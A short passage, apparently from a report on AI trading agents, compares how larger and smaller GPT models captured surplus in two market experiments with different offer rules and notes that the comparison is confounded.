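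The two experiments with open offers fit this explanation. GPT-5 captured more of the surplus than GPT-5 mini in Chupilkin's version, where each agent had one turn per period and could not wait for a slightly better price. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 mini in Struski and colleagues' market, where agents could keep adjusting their offers by a cent. The models and markets differ in other ways too, so a proper test would run the same models under both sets of rules.
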